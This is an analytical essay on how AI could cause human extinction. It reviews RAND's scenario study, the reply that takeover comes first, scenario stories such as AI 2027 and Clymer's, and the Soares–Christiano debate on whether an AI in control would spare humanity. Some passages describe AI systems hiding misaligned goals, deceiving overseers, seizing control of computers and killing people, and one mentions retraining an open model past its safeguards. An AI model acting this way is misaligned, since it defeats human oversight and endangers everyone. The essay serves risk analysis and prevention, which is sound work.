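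Dubber and Lazar offer a pathway of their own, in which states build autonomous cyber weapons and lose control of them, and they want governments to prepare for it now. Looking at particular pathways lets them distinguish dangers that would look the same from the general premises alone. A robot weapon that escapes control soon needs fuel, ammunition and repairs, which limits the damage it can do. Software does not have those needs, although it still depends on working computers and electricity.

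Their pathway stops well short of extinction. They define catastrophe broadly enough to include the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, at the lower end of the scale. By Sienicki and Sienicki's standard, their argument supports only the early steps towards extinction, and the later steps would need further arguments.

The demand for a pathway can become unreasonable. A critic can always divide a step into smaller ones and ask for an argument for each, and no forecast of an unprecedented event could satisfy a critic who kept doing this. Adding detail would not help much either. Sienicki and Sienicki complain that stories about future AI often contain more detail than the evidence warrants. They ask only for support for the main transitions, rather than a complete account of how the future will go.

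### RAND's study of three technologies

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon tried to supply the missing last step in RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. They tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity." They counted only the death of every human as extinction. They left motives aside and asked whether an AI could cause extinction if it tried.

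In Scientific American, Vermeer says the team doubted that estimates of extinction risk were much use to policymakers. Forecasters often put the chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100 at between 0 and 10%, but a percentage doesn't describe what the AI would have to do. The team therefore analyzed how an AI might exploit each of three threats that people commonly regard as existential: nuclear war, disease and climate change. They also considered what would stand in the AI's way and whether anyone would survive. The Sociable's news article *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) calls this a wargame, but Vermeer describes an analysis of scenarios.

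**Nuclear weapons.** The team considered a government that gives AI a role in nuclear decisions, an AI that deceives the people making those decisions, and an AI that takes control of the weapons without permission. They found no plausible way for any of these to end in extinction. Nine countries have a little over 12,000 warheads in total. Even if an AI could launch them all, Vermeer expects some people would survive. No matter how intelligent the AI is, people are too dispersed for the explosions to reach everyone, there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland, and there would be less ash than after the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

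**Pathogens.** The team took engineered pathogens more seriously. They thought these could probably kill nearly everyone who caught them, and that an AI could help spread them around the world. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves, which an AI would have to infect later or kill in some other way. The team warned that by then, the infrastructure that AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down." They could not determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out either.

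**Geoengineering** means deliberately altering the climate. Vermeer thinks that people could survive ordinary global warming even if an AI accelerated it, if necessary by moving to the poles. But some greenhouse gases are far more potent than carbon dioxide, and the team concluded that releasing enough of them could leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The report, as quoted in The Sociable, calls this scenario "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis." The report also says it is unclear how AI would help to bring it about, so the team had found a mechanism for extinction but not a complete pathway to it from AI.

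Vermeer calls all of the extinction scenarios "immensely challenging to carry out" and says none could happen by accident. He still thinks it is "not absurd" to say that AI could kill everyone. He opposes shutting down AI development as a precaution because people greatly value its likely benefits. That conclusion depends on how one weighs the benefits against the risk, which the study of weapons and survivors could not settle.

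Examining each technology separately may understate the danger. The RAND team acknowledged that a capable adversary might use several methods together, so that no single one would have to kill everybody. Survivors of a first disaster would also be more vulnerable to the next, including a natural one. Nuclear weapons could therefore contribute to extinction even if they could not cause it alone. But coordinating several attacks would take more work than carrying out any one of them, and would give people more chances to notice and intervene.

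The study sounds more reassuring than its findings because of the hypothesis the team chose, which was that no convincing extinction scenario exists. One such scenario would refute this hypothesis, but failing to find one could never prove it, since the search might have missed something. The team examined three technologies, found that one might refute the hypothesis, and could not rule out another. Had they started with the hypothesis that AI could cause extinction, they could have reported the same results as a failure to refute it. The word "conclusively" also sets a standard that few scenarios about future technology could meet.

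### What an AI would need on any route

The RAND team drew on the three cases to list four things an AI would need to kill everyone. Vermeer says in Scientific American that an AI lacking any of the four would fail. The four are shared requirements, meaning conditions that many pathways depend on, so the absence of one would block all of those pathways. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI that met all four, perhaps without intending to.

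None of the four requirements mentions warheads, pathogens or gases. Someone who accepts the general premises could therefore object that the team studied three pathways and ended up with requirements about goals and capability, which those premises already cover. The table compares each requirement with the premise it most resembles.

| What the AI would need | Closest general premise | What the requirement adds |
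|---|---|---|
| An objective to cause extinction | Its goals conflict with human survival | Indifference to people is not enough |
| Control over key physical systems | It is far more capable than humans | It must have access to those systems as well as the skill to use them |
| The ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions | It is far more capable than humans | Very little, if persuasion and concealment are mental skills |
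| The ability to continue without human support | It is far more capable than humans | Machines must be able to supply its power, parts and repairs |

The objection is largely right about persuasion and concealment. A superintelligence should be good at deceiving people. It might still fail to deceive everyone for long enough, because the people looking for it may have other AI systems to help them.

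Controlling physical systems is different from being independent of human support. A brilliant AI in a data center might design a robot that could repair the data center, but someone would still have to build the robot. These requirements depend on the state of the world as well as the AI's abilities, so a forecaster could accept both general premises and still doubt that an AI would meet the requirements by a given date. Observers can also track these requirements over time. A separate RAND paper on robotics raises the possibility that a software update could one day let a hostile AI act through millions of robots. If robots become that common, the need for physical access will be a much weaker barrier.

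Access to real-world systems matters for a loss of control as well as for extinction. Axios includes it among the things AI would have to get much better at before humanity could lose control. RAND also requires that an AI be able to function after the people who maintain it are gone.

RAND's requirement that the AI have the objective of causing extinction conflicts most directly with the general argument. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to die as a side effect of the AI pursuing other goals. An AI might still adopt killing people as an intermediate goal, for example to stop them from interfering, and that would satisfy RAND's requirement. But the team's case for requiring intent depends partly on their view, reported by The Sociable, that geoengineering on the necessary scale could not be unintentional because the AI would have to hide it from human observers. An AI that had already taken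 over would not need to hide anything, and it might ruin the climate in the course of some industrial project without intending to kill anyone.

### The reply that control comes first

The Existential Risk Observatory published a reply the month after RAND's report, arguing that RAND's team had examined events in the wrong order. It said that conquerors seldom take a territory by killing everyone in it. Instead, they show enough strength to make further resistance seem pointless. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, or roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and was followed by the country's surrender.

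On this account, an AI would first take control of humanity, which might require relatively few deaths. It could manipulate people's beliefs through the media, or steal money and hire people to do what it needed. Once in control, it could bring about extinction by any means and over any length of time, without having to kill nearly everyone at once while its opponents could still fight back.

The order matters a great deal to the dispersal argument. An isolated community might outlast an epidemic that spread over a few months, but its chances would be much worse against a power that controlled the rest of the world and could search for it for centuries. Before it harmed people, the AI could also build whatever it needed to run without them, and it would no longer need secrecy.

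The total probability of extinction combines both orders of events. For an AI with misaligned goals:

P(extinction) = P(control first) × P(extinction | control first) + P(no control first) × P(extinction | no control first)

The RAND scenarios mostly concern the second term of the sum, in which an AI attacks while humans still run the world. The Observatory discusses the first. Suppose, with invented figures, that the probability of extinction is 0.5 if the AI gains control first and 0.001 if it does not. If the chance of gaining control first is 0.1, the total is about 0.051, and nearly all of it comes from the first term. If that chance is 0.001, the total is about 0.0015, and most of it comes from the second. The physical obstacles RAND describes could therefore be very important or almost irrelevant, depending on how likely takeover is.

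A sceptic will answer that the Observatory has assumed the step in dispute. Germany already had an army in the Netherlands when it bombed Rotterdam, and the Dutch knew it could bomb other cities, whereas an AI would begin without an army. Someone still has to explain how it would acquire comparable power while people could switch off its computers, or why they couldn't. Manipulation and hired help begin to explain this, but the Observatory concedes that its account is speculative and that calculation could do little to prove or disprove it.

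The German occupation is also weak evidence that an AI's control would be permanent, since other armies ended the occupation in 1945, five years after it began. An AI that controlled the whole world would face no outside armies, but the defeat of a single country does not show that such control is achievable. Defenders of the Observatory's argument also point to historical genocides as evidence that killing is easy for a power in control, even with simple technology. But the perpetrators had many people to carry out their orders. An AI would need equally obedient people, or machines to replace them, so two of RAND's requirements would still apply.

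Even if the sceptic's answer is right, the Observatory has identified a limit of the study. An AI that could not kill everyone by surprise might still be able to take control and kill them later. The study also does not estimate the chance of a takeover in which people survive. RAND researchers have examined loss of control separately. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences, and treats it as a distinct class of risk that needs its own emergency plans.

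Moon, a mathematician and one of three co-authors on the extinction study, later worked with the RAND policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux on gradual disempowerment, which Boudreaux discusses in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026). The obstacles to killing every human do not protect against gradual disempowerment.

### What known technologies can show about unknown ones

The Observatory also objected that RAND gave no reason why a future AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering. An AI might combine existing technologies in new ways or invent something no human has thought of. Vermeer mentions the idea that a superintelligence would use advanced nanotechnology, but the study did not examine it.

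A study of known technologies can still show that extinction is physically possible by finding one that could kill everyone, and discovering other methods would not change that conclusion. The geoengineering result is important for this reason, even though AI's role in it is unclear. The negative result for nuclear weapons is much narrower because it does not apply to other technologies.

The nuclear finding may not even apply to a larger arsenal, because it depends partly on what people have chosen to build. The Debrief, a news site, quotes Edward Geist of RAND as saying that today's nuclear weapons could probably not cause human extinction. He adds that a country that really wanted to could apparently build an arsenal that plausibly would. Nobody has done so, and an AI that tried would need enormous industrial resources and a way to stop people from interfering.

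The history of technology gives reason to doubt that any list of extinction methods is complete. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives the example of viruses, which were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, although biological warfare is now a real risk. Someone conducting RAND's study in 1800 would have known about epidemics but not viruses, and could not have included nuclear weapons. A list made today may have similar gaps, and a superintelligence might discover the missing methods much faster than people have discovered new ones in the past.

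That does not make a suitable unknown technology likely. Many imaginable things are physically impossible, and others would take too much energy or too long to build. The last two centuries of invention produced nuclear weapons, but according to RAND's analysis, existing arsenals are not enough to cause extinction. A forecaster still has to leave some probability for methods that nobody has considered, because additional routes can raise the total probability of extinction. The study gives no figure for this. Forecasters will set it higher if they expect a superintelligence to approach the limits of physics than if they expect new inventions to face the same practical obstacles as old ones.

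RAND's four requirements may apply to unknown technologies better than its verdict on any one weapon does. If a method had to reach isolated communities in a second stage, the AI would still have to be able to keep working after the first. But if a method killed everyone at once, an AI that did not care about its own survival could use it without being able to maintain itself. The claim that all four requirements apply to every route is therefore an inference from three cases.

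## The view that scenarios matter for prevention more than for the estimate

People who hold this view write detailed stories about AI catastrophe to find out what would have to go wrong and who could have stopped it. A story can help with that even if it is much too specific to be probable and doesn't change a reader's estimate of the total risk.

One such story is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, a month-by-month account of how an American company might build superintelligence and lose control of it. *AI 2027* calls accurate prediction an impossible task but considers the attempt worthwhile, as it is when the US military plays out a conflict over Taiwan. Eli Lifland, one of its five authors, said on the AI risk podcast AXRP (*50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that detailed claims are less likely to be true than vague ones but give people something specific to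 examine.

Writers cannot avoid this problem by choosing the most likely event at every step. Lifland gives the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. Such a writer would never include it, yet the chance that it happens at least once in three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67%. A realistic story therefore needs some surprises, even though any particular surprise will probably not happen.

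Some people who hold this view distrust the total estimate. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), Nielsen complains that people at AI companies quote their probability of doom as if their own choices did not affect it. He also points out that a strong enough argument for a danger may help to avert it. If someone around 1940 had published a convincing argument that nuclear weapons would set fire to the atmosphere, governments would have been much less likely to build them.

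### Five answers to "who?"

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at Toronto, wrote stories of AI catastrophe for people who ask "But how?" *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that people will not act together to prevent such a catastrophe unless they know that others also find it plausible. Someone who privately takes the danger seriously may still feel odd bringing it up. Critch and Tsimerman published the stories to make that easier and to build support for prevention.

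They define omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans, so some of their cases would fall short of extinction. They sort the cases by whether anyone intends the killing and, if so, who does.

| Who intends to kill | The story that illustrates it |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Machines dominate the economy and then politics. Farmland goes to more profitable uses, and most of the remaining people starve. |
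| States | Countries give drones fixed rules for retaliation. One border violation triggers another until there is a world war. |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight their own governments, and one of them releases a disease. |
| Individuals | A small group that wants humanity dead rehearses an attack with AI in simulated worlds. |
| An AI | AI systems seize power, win a war with the help of human allies, and kill the survivors once they no longer need them. |

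A case counts as intentional if someone means to kill at least some people and nearly everyone dies as a result. A case that fits several classes goes in the first one listed, so the AI class contains only killings that no human intended.

Critch and Tsimerman say that their five classes cover every possible omnicide. The list is useful for finding gaps in prevention, because humanity has to avoid all five to survive, but it doesn't show how likely each class is. Only one class consists of omnicides intended by an AI, and that class could account for nearly all of the risk or almost none. The list also leaves out extinction through falling birth rates, because Critch and Tsimerman chose to cover only killing.

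### Catastrophe without misaligned goals

Misaligned goals can matter in more than one of the table's classes, because an AI can have misaligned goals without intending to kill anyone. If people died as a side effect of an AI's other projects, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, the AI would have misaligned goals, but the deaths would belong in the "nobody" class. We have to look at how the AI systems in each story behave to find out whether misaligned goals are the only crux, meaning the only question whose answer would substantially change the estimate.

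**Misuse** is the clearer of two test cases. In the story about individuals, the AI does what its users want. Developers could train AI to refuse, but a group could still build or retrain a system to help it kill people. That system would have the goals the group intended, so it would not be misaligned by the definition used here.

Nielsen reports that a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt needed only a few hundred dollars to retrain an openly available language model so that it gave far more help with dangerous biology. This is good evidence that safeguards on open models are weak. It is weaker evidence about models that developers keep on their own computers, because outsiders cannot freely retrain them.

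What worries Nielsen most is that AI might discover a "recipe for ruin," a cheap and simple technology that could end humanity. Nielsen lists four hopes for avoiding disaster: that there is no such recipe, that AI cannot find it, that safeguards keep it from people, and that nobody who obtains it is willing and able to use it. The risk is the probability that all four hopes fail:

P(ruin) = P(recipe exists) × P(AI finds it | it exists) × P(people obtain it | AI finds it) × P(someone uses it | people obtain it)

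The AI's goals affect the third factor, because a well-behaved system might refuse to share the recipe, but they don't affect whether the recipe exists. Nielsen thinks it probably does. He describes a long exchange with an acquaintance he greatly respects who thinks it extremely unlikely, and says neither could prove his case. They disagree about the extinction mechanism. If attackers have no prospect of controlling the world afterwards, the obstacles RAND identified, such as isolated communities, fully apply to them. Someone estimating the risk of misuse therefore has much more reason to ask how everyone would die than someone estimating the risk of a takeover.

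Gradual disempowerment is harder to classify. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about unintended deaths, people first let AI handle business letters because it is patient and competent, then befriend robots and give some of them legal rights. Politicians promise to follow the advice of AI systems, which are better at finding policies. By the time machines outnumber people as consumers and voters, people have too little money or influence to save the farms.

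Nobody in this story sets out to kill humanity, but the machines own themselves and kill violent protesters as if they were pests. Their makers would presumably have rejected such behavior, so the story does not show that disempowerment can happen without misaligned goals.

A better test would be an economy in which every AI faithfully serves its owner. Competition could still do great harm, because a company that kept land for farming might lose business to one that did not, and people who owned no machines might have nothing left to sell. But the owners would need food too, and they could order their machines to grow it. Obedient AI could therefore plausibly deprive most people of influence permanently, or even let many of them starve, though it is less clear why it would kill the owners.

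How much these routes matter to a forecast depends on how much risk a person already attributes to misaligned AI. Suppose for simplicity that a catastrophe can have only one cause. Someone who gives misaligned AI a 90% chance of causing one has at most 10 percentage points left for everything else, so their forecast depends almost entirely on misaligned goals. For someone who puts that chance at 2%, a 3% risk from misuse would be more than half of the total. Nielsen thinks many sceptics mistakenly dismiss the whole risk because they find it implausible that AI would escape human control.

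### When protection against one danger increases another

Critch and Tsimerman say that each of their classes calls for different preventive measures, but they do not recommend any. They explain that any power to prevent omnicide has to belong to somebody, and that whether to centralize it is a political question.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist affiliated with Harvard and OpenAI, gives a practical reason for considering several scenarios in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026). He argues that a measure that makes one scenario less likely may make another more likely. His main example is the choice between central control of AI and wide distribution. Restricting the best models to governments and trusted organizations could keep them from terrorists, but it could also help a few people seize power, which is a reason to give the public, the press and the courts access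 as well.

Barak guesses that if AI turns out badly, the cause will be a "hot mess" of several problems rather than a single one. In one example, people blame AI for heavy job losses, and terrorists then use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The US government panics and stops the general release of new models, so only the companies' own researchers and the security services can use the best systems. Rumors spread about what those systems can do, and China responds with a secret program of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

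A scenario like this can reverse a decision without changing the estimate of total risk. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 10%, with 6 percentage points from misuse, 2 from a war or dictatorship that results from secrecy and rivalry, and 2 from misaligned AI. She is considering a rule that would restrict the best models to trusted users. She expects it to halve the risk from misuse, raise the risk from war or dictatorship by half, and leave the risk from misaligned AI unchanged. Then she reads Barak's story and decides that she should swap the first two figures, giving 2 points to misuse and 6 to war or dictatorship.

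| Source of risk | Before reading: no rule | Before reading: with rule | After reading: no rule | After reading: with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 6% | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| War or dictatorship | 2% | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| Misaligned AI | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Total | 10% | 8% | 10% | 12% |

Her estimate without the rule is 10% both times, but she supports the rule before reading the story and opposes it afterwards. More generally, if the rule cuts the risk of misuse, m, by a fraction a, and raises the risk of war or dictatorship, w, by a fraction b, it lowers the total only when:

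a × m > b × w

Barak's story draws attention to b, which a government alarmed by an attack might forget. But the story cannot show how large b is, and nobody has measured b. A forecaster would need some reason beyond this one story to change her numbers this much.

Some measures avoid this problem. Barak thinks better methods for controlling AI and stronger defenses against disease would each help in most of his scenarios. A forecaster can support both without knowing how her 10% divides among the scenarios.

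People who think the method of extinction is irrelevant also reply that all these scenarios need very capable AI, so deciding not to build it would block them all, and nobody would have to choose among them. Barak answers that "pausing AI" could mean at least six different things, from ending all AI research to switching off existing models. Companies that had to stop training new models but could keep selling old ones might compete even harder for customers. Inspections intrusive enough to enforce a pause could also concentrate power. He still wants governments to consider a verifiable pause, but he objects to treating the word "pause" as a complete plan.

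Some of the people behind *AI 2027* have since turned to this kind of planning. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote it, and his colleagues want the United States and China to agree on a "verified slowdown." The slowdown would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

### Three stories and what they leave out

Scenarios tend to be most detailed where their authors think people could still change the outcome. Two other stories are useful to compare with *AI 2027*.

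In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025), Joshua Clymer imagines a takeover that begins in early 2025 and lasts about two years. Cognitive Revolution's *Blueprint for AI Armageddon* introduces Clymer as a safety researcher at Redwood Research. In the scenario, a model called U3 becomes far more capable through repeated self-improvement. It develops misaligned goals, hides them by acting cooperative, and secretly gains control of its developer's computers.

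Critch's earlier stories, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), have no such villain. Humanity dies out, but no single person or machine is the cause. "Multipolar" means that many powerful actors exist at once. In one story, automated companies trade mainly with each other until the resources people need run out. Critch calls the underlying pattern a "robust agent-agnostic process," meaning that the result hardly depends on which participant does which part. His most obvious examples are wars and economies.

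| Story | What it specifies closely | What it leaves loose | How people die |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Computing power, research speed, security and the race with China | Why the AI has the particular goals it has | Mainly disease |
| Clymer | Self-improvement, concealment and control of the developer | How typical U3's goals would be | Disease and war |
| Critch | Competition among automated companies | Which company or AI is responsible | Loss of resources needed for life |

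*AI 2027* gives unusually specific numbers. By early 2026, AI helps its fictional company, OpenBrain, make progress on algorithms 50% faster than it would without AI. A year later, its AI can triple the pace. China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI and steals one of OpenBrain's models to catch up. These figures help readers see why OpenBrain's lead is short and why its managers feel unable to stop when they find signs of misalignment.

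The authors had much less to go on when they chose the AI's goals. Lifland told AXRP that they forced themselves to pick something specific, and he thinks they gave it a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. He considers the deaths "overdetermined" once everyone relies on misaligned AI to run the world, and says the authors simply assumed a biological weapon. The AI systems take control first, as in the Existential Risk Observatory's reply to RAND, and kill people in 2030, after making sure that they can survive without humans.

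Clymer's story contains more about the biology, but its takeover also begins long before most people die. For prevention, it makes sense to concentrate on the earlier events, because people can do little about an AI's method once it has irreversible control. The stories are much less useful for estimating the probability of extinction given takeover, since they mostly assume the answer.

The stories also suggest different precautions. Clymer's story supports closely monitoring models inside the company that builds them, before public release. Such monitoring would do little in Critch's scenario, because if one company withdrew its AI from the market, a competitor would take over its business. Governments or companies would instead have to change the rules for everyone.

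*AI 2027* has one ending in which the race continues and a more hopeful one in which OpenBrain slows down and a few months prove to be just enough to make the AI safe. Lifland and his colleagues tried for some time to write a version in which humanity succeeded even if that work took much longer, but they could not make the international politics believable. Their difficulty suggests that a country's lead over its rivals may limit how careful it can be. But it is evidence about what a few well-informed people could imagine, and governments sometimes reach agreements that few experts expected.

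### When critics refute the story

A detailed story gives critics more to attack. Lifland says that including extraordinary events makes *AI 2027* more realistic, but also lets critics pick out one that will almost certainly not happen. They may then feel that they have refuted the risk as well. Vivid detail can also have the opposite effect, making an improbable story feel likely.

The best protection is to publish several stories that depend on different assumptions. *AI 2027* has two endings partly because its authors worried that a single one would make them look too confident, and they offered prizes for alternative scenarios. Showing that robots will never gain legal rights would refute Critch and Tsimerman's story about unintended deaths but not the one about drones. But proof that AI cannot make itself much more capable would undermine both Clymer's story and *AI 2027*.

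Authors should also say in advance what would count against their claims. *AI 2027* says that concrete predictions are partly meant to let people judge years later who was right. At publication, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for superhuman AI, although their median estimates were somewhat later. If 2027 passes without superhuman AI, that will count against their timing, but it will be little evidence about whether a company in a close race would ignore warnings from its own safety staff.

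Even a large collection of scenarios will have gaps. Nielsen argues that any pathway people can describe in detail requires no superhuman intelligence, so the pathways that only a superintelligence could find will always be missing. This is true of inventing a plan, but people can also describe plans that no human could carry out, such as deceiving every employee of a company for a year. Scenarios can therefore help people guard against some superhuman abilities, but not against a technology nobody has thought of.

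### When a story is dangerous to publish

Critics who ask for a convincing pathway to extinction may be asking for something that nobody should publish. Nielsen points out that the most direct way to prove the danger would be to describe each step in detail, and that every improvement in the description would increase the danger. He quotes an AI investor who complained that pessimists never explain convincingly how things would go wrong. Nielsen understands the frustration but thinks people should be glad the explanations are vague.

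The original version of Nielsen's 2026 talk included a section on specific pandemic agents, using only material that was already public. In *Which Future?* (2026), he explains that he left the section out of the published text because he saw no good reason to collect such details in one place. He expected critics to call the result too vague, but thought they would have called the full version irresponsible.

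Even hinting at a dangerous design can do harm. Nielsen cites Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, who said there was a way to make a bomb so simple that he did not want to describe it. After John McPhee published the remark in a book, at least two people worked out plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody built them, and Nielsen thinks this is probably because nuclear material is scarce. Scarcity would not stop someone from building a weapon that needed only common materials.

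Prevention seldom requires the dangerous details. A story can explain how an AI escaped supervision, which warnings its developers ignored and who might have intervened, while naming only the general type of extinction mechanism. Critch and Tsimerman do roughly this, and their stories about war between companies and governments would be no more useful to a legislator if they included instructions for causing extinction. Some people make the weaker reply that governments already know about the realistic scenarios and that almost no reader could carry one out. Most readers probably couldn't, but the danger comes from the few who could.

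This solution works better for people who want to prevent a catastrophe than for those who want to estimate its probability. If responsible authors leave out the mechanism, its absence from their scenarios is weak evidence that no mechanism exists. But sceptics cannot be expected to raise their estimates because of details that nobody will show them. RAND's researchers partly avoided this problem by describing the obstacles an AI would face without explaining how to overcome them.

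## Whether an AI that took control would kill everyone

An AI with irreversible control over humanity could kill everyone by any means it chose, as the Existential Risk Observatory argued in its reply to RAND. But it might have no reason to. People who agree that such an AI would have misaligned goals still disagree about what it would do after taking control, and therefore about the probability of extinction given takeover, the last factor in the four-factor product. The best-known exchange on the subject was between Nate Soares and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in 2023.

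### Soares on an indifferent AI

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people but could achieve its own goals better with more resources. He gives two reasons why everyone would die, and thinks either would be enough.

One reason an AI that took control might kill everyone is that living things, and the sunlight they depend on, would be useful to it. Soares recalls that burning everything alive on a square meter of land would yield about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, though he hadn't checked the figure for years. He argues that an AI wouldn't have to choose between Earth's energy and the far larger supply elsewhere in the universe, because it could use every source that yields more energy than it takes to reach. It could also kill people by surrounding the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell that collects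 the Sun's energy, which would make Earth freeze.

His other reason, which Bensinger shares, is that people could build a rival superintelligence. Soares thinks killing people would be easier than monitoring them well enough to catch every attempt.

The survival of cows and horses does not reassure Soares. He thinks people keep cows largely because nobody can yet turn the same matter into something more useful. The number of horses fell dramatically after the car was invented, and the remaining ones are alive because some people enjoy having them around. An AI that enjoyed having people around would spare them too, but Soares thinks that making an AI care about people even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole problem of giving it the right goals.

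### Christiano on the cost of sparing people

In a comment below the post, Christiano guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. With so little to gain, even a very small preference for keeping people alive, or for killing them, would matter more to the AI than the extra resources. He complained that Soares had not discussed whether an AI would have such a preference, which he considered the crux.

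For an AI that took control, the main drawback of keeping Earth livable would be delay. If it built factories and power stations as fast as it could, it would wreck the human habitat and kill a lot of people. Christiano finds this much more plausible than people dying because the AI built a Dyson sphere. He guesses that keeping Earth livable would delay the AI by "more like a month than a year." He adds that the delay should be hours or days on the views common at MIRI, where people expect technology to advance very quickly once superintelligence exists.

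Even a month's delay would lose some resources for an AI that wants to colonize space, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies are continually passing out of reach. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks the AI could avoid destroying Earth by doing more of its industrial growth in space, and that this would probably take less than a year longer and forgo something like a billionth of the resources it could ever use. At a billionth per year, a month's delay would forgo about one part in 12 billion.

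The comparison the AI has to make is simple. Let c be the share of its resources that it would lose by keeping people alive, and w the largest share it is willing to lose for that purpose. It spares them if:

w > c

If c is one part in 12 billion and w is one part in a billion, the AI would be willing to give up 12 times as much as necessary.

Christiano thinks a w of that size is quite likely. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving the environment, on treating fictional characters well and on honoring gods that most of them do not believe in. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, and sees many ways it could end up caring slightly about the civilization that created it. He could see putting the chance of this as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%.

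He also doubts that fear of a rival would determine whether the AI killed everyone, because a very powerful AI could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to less than one in a billion using less than a trillionth of its resources. Carl Shulman, another researcher who joined the discussion, pointed out that it could assign several superintelligent guards to every person without using many more resources than it takes to keep that person alive.

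None of this makes takeover safe. Christiano thinks the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths is "more like a 50% than a 99% chance." He did not give a separate figure for extinction, which would have to be lower. He lists three causes of death that he considers more likely than complete indifference:

- **War between AI systems.** A few days' delay hardly reduces what all the AI systems can obtain together, but it could cost one of them most of its share. Christiano thinks this is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.
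- **Weakness.** An AI that is not yet very powerful might kill people to carry out a threat, or because it has no other reliable way to stop them from resisting.
- **Other preferences.** It might want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data center, be too impatient to wait a month, or simply dislike people.

Soares replied that he had not thought much about the question and had meant only to explain why a wholly indifferent AI would kill everyone. He conceded that an AI was moderately likely to care a tiny bit about something resembling humans. But he expected it to build an improved imitation of them, and he would count that as killing the originals. He also expected a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, which would leave little time for the wars that worry Christiano.

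### Why an AI might refuse a tiny price

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, argues that a loss can be tiny and still not be worth accepting. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sky, so an AI that left a hole in its Dyson sphere to let light reach Earth would lose that share of its energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77.18. Arnault could easily afford it, but he would not give it to a stranger without a reason. Even if he spent his fortune at random, $77 at a time, he would make fewer than three billion purchases, out of far more possible ones.

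People might not be able to earn the sunlight by working for the AI, even though economists since David Ricardo have shown that two countries can both gain from trade when one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky replies that this result assumes that both countries continue to exist. It does not show that people could use their sunlight to produce more of what the AI wants than the AI could produce with the same sunlight. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but the work was not always worth the cost of feeding them.

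Yudkowsky was answering people who think the Solar System is so big that even an AI with no concern for humanity would leave Earth alone, and he is right that they are mistaken. Christiano instead expects the AI to have a reason to spare people. They disagree about how likely an AI is to care about people, but largely agree about what would follow if it did or didn't. Yudkowsky calculates that 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that falls on Earth, could keep everyone's body running if an AI wanted that. Christiano accepts that an AI with no concern for people might kill them for resources.

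A reader of Greenblatt's notes objected that someone can care slightly about something without setting aside even a small share of their resources for it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05 buys only peaches, rather than filling 1% of the pantry with apples. A billionth of everything an AI could reach might be an entire galaxy of a hundred billion stars, and an AI that would give up a thousand stars to save humanity would still refuse to give up that many.

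Greenblatt answered that he meant an AI that would give up a small share of its resources no matter how much that share could buy. He thinks this kind of concern for people is fairly natural, because even people with rather utilitarian views probably would not kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. He agrees that an AI that cared only about how matter ends up arranged would have no reason to keep people alive. Other readers thought he was generalizing from a single species. That criticism is fair, since nobody has yet observed the settled preferences of any other mind as capable as a human's.

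In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would pick up a concern for people merely because the idea appears in its training data. Even if it did, they say, most ways of caring slightly about people would turn out badly. An AI might grant every human wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction, or hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might preserve humanity but edit it first, much as people might edit painful parasites out of nature if they could. It might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals on Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations and expect reality to be stranger.

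This is a better argument for existential catastrophe than for extinction. People who had to live by the morals of the 2020s forever would have lost control of their future, but they would be alive. Yudkowsky and Soares would call that a tragedy on a cosmic scale. A forecaster can agree and still put the chance of extinction well below 100%.

The behavior of present AI systems cannot show how much a superintelligence would care about humans. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice, because its reasons for acting that way might stop applying once it could remake the world. The same uncertainty is a reason not to be sure that a superintelligence would not care. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly nice?*, a 2024 post that asked for better arguments on both sides, described the dispute as "unresolved."

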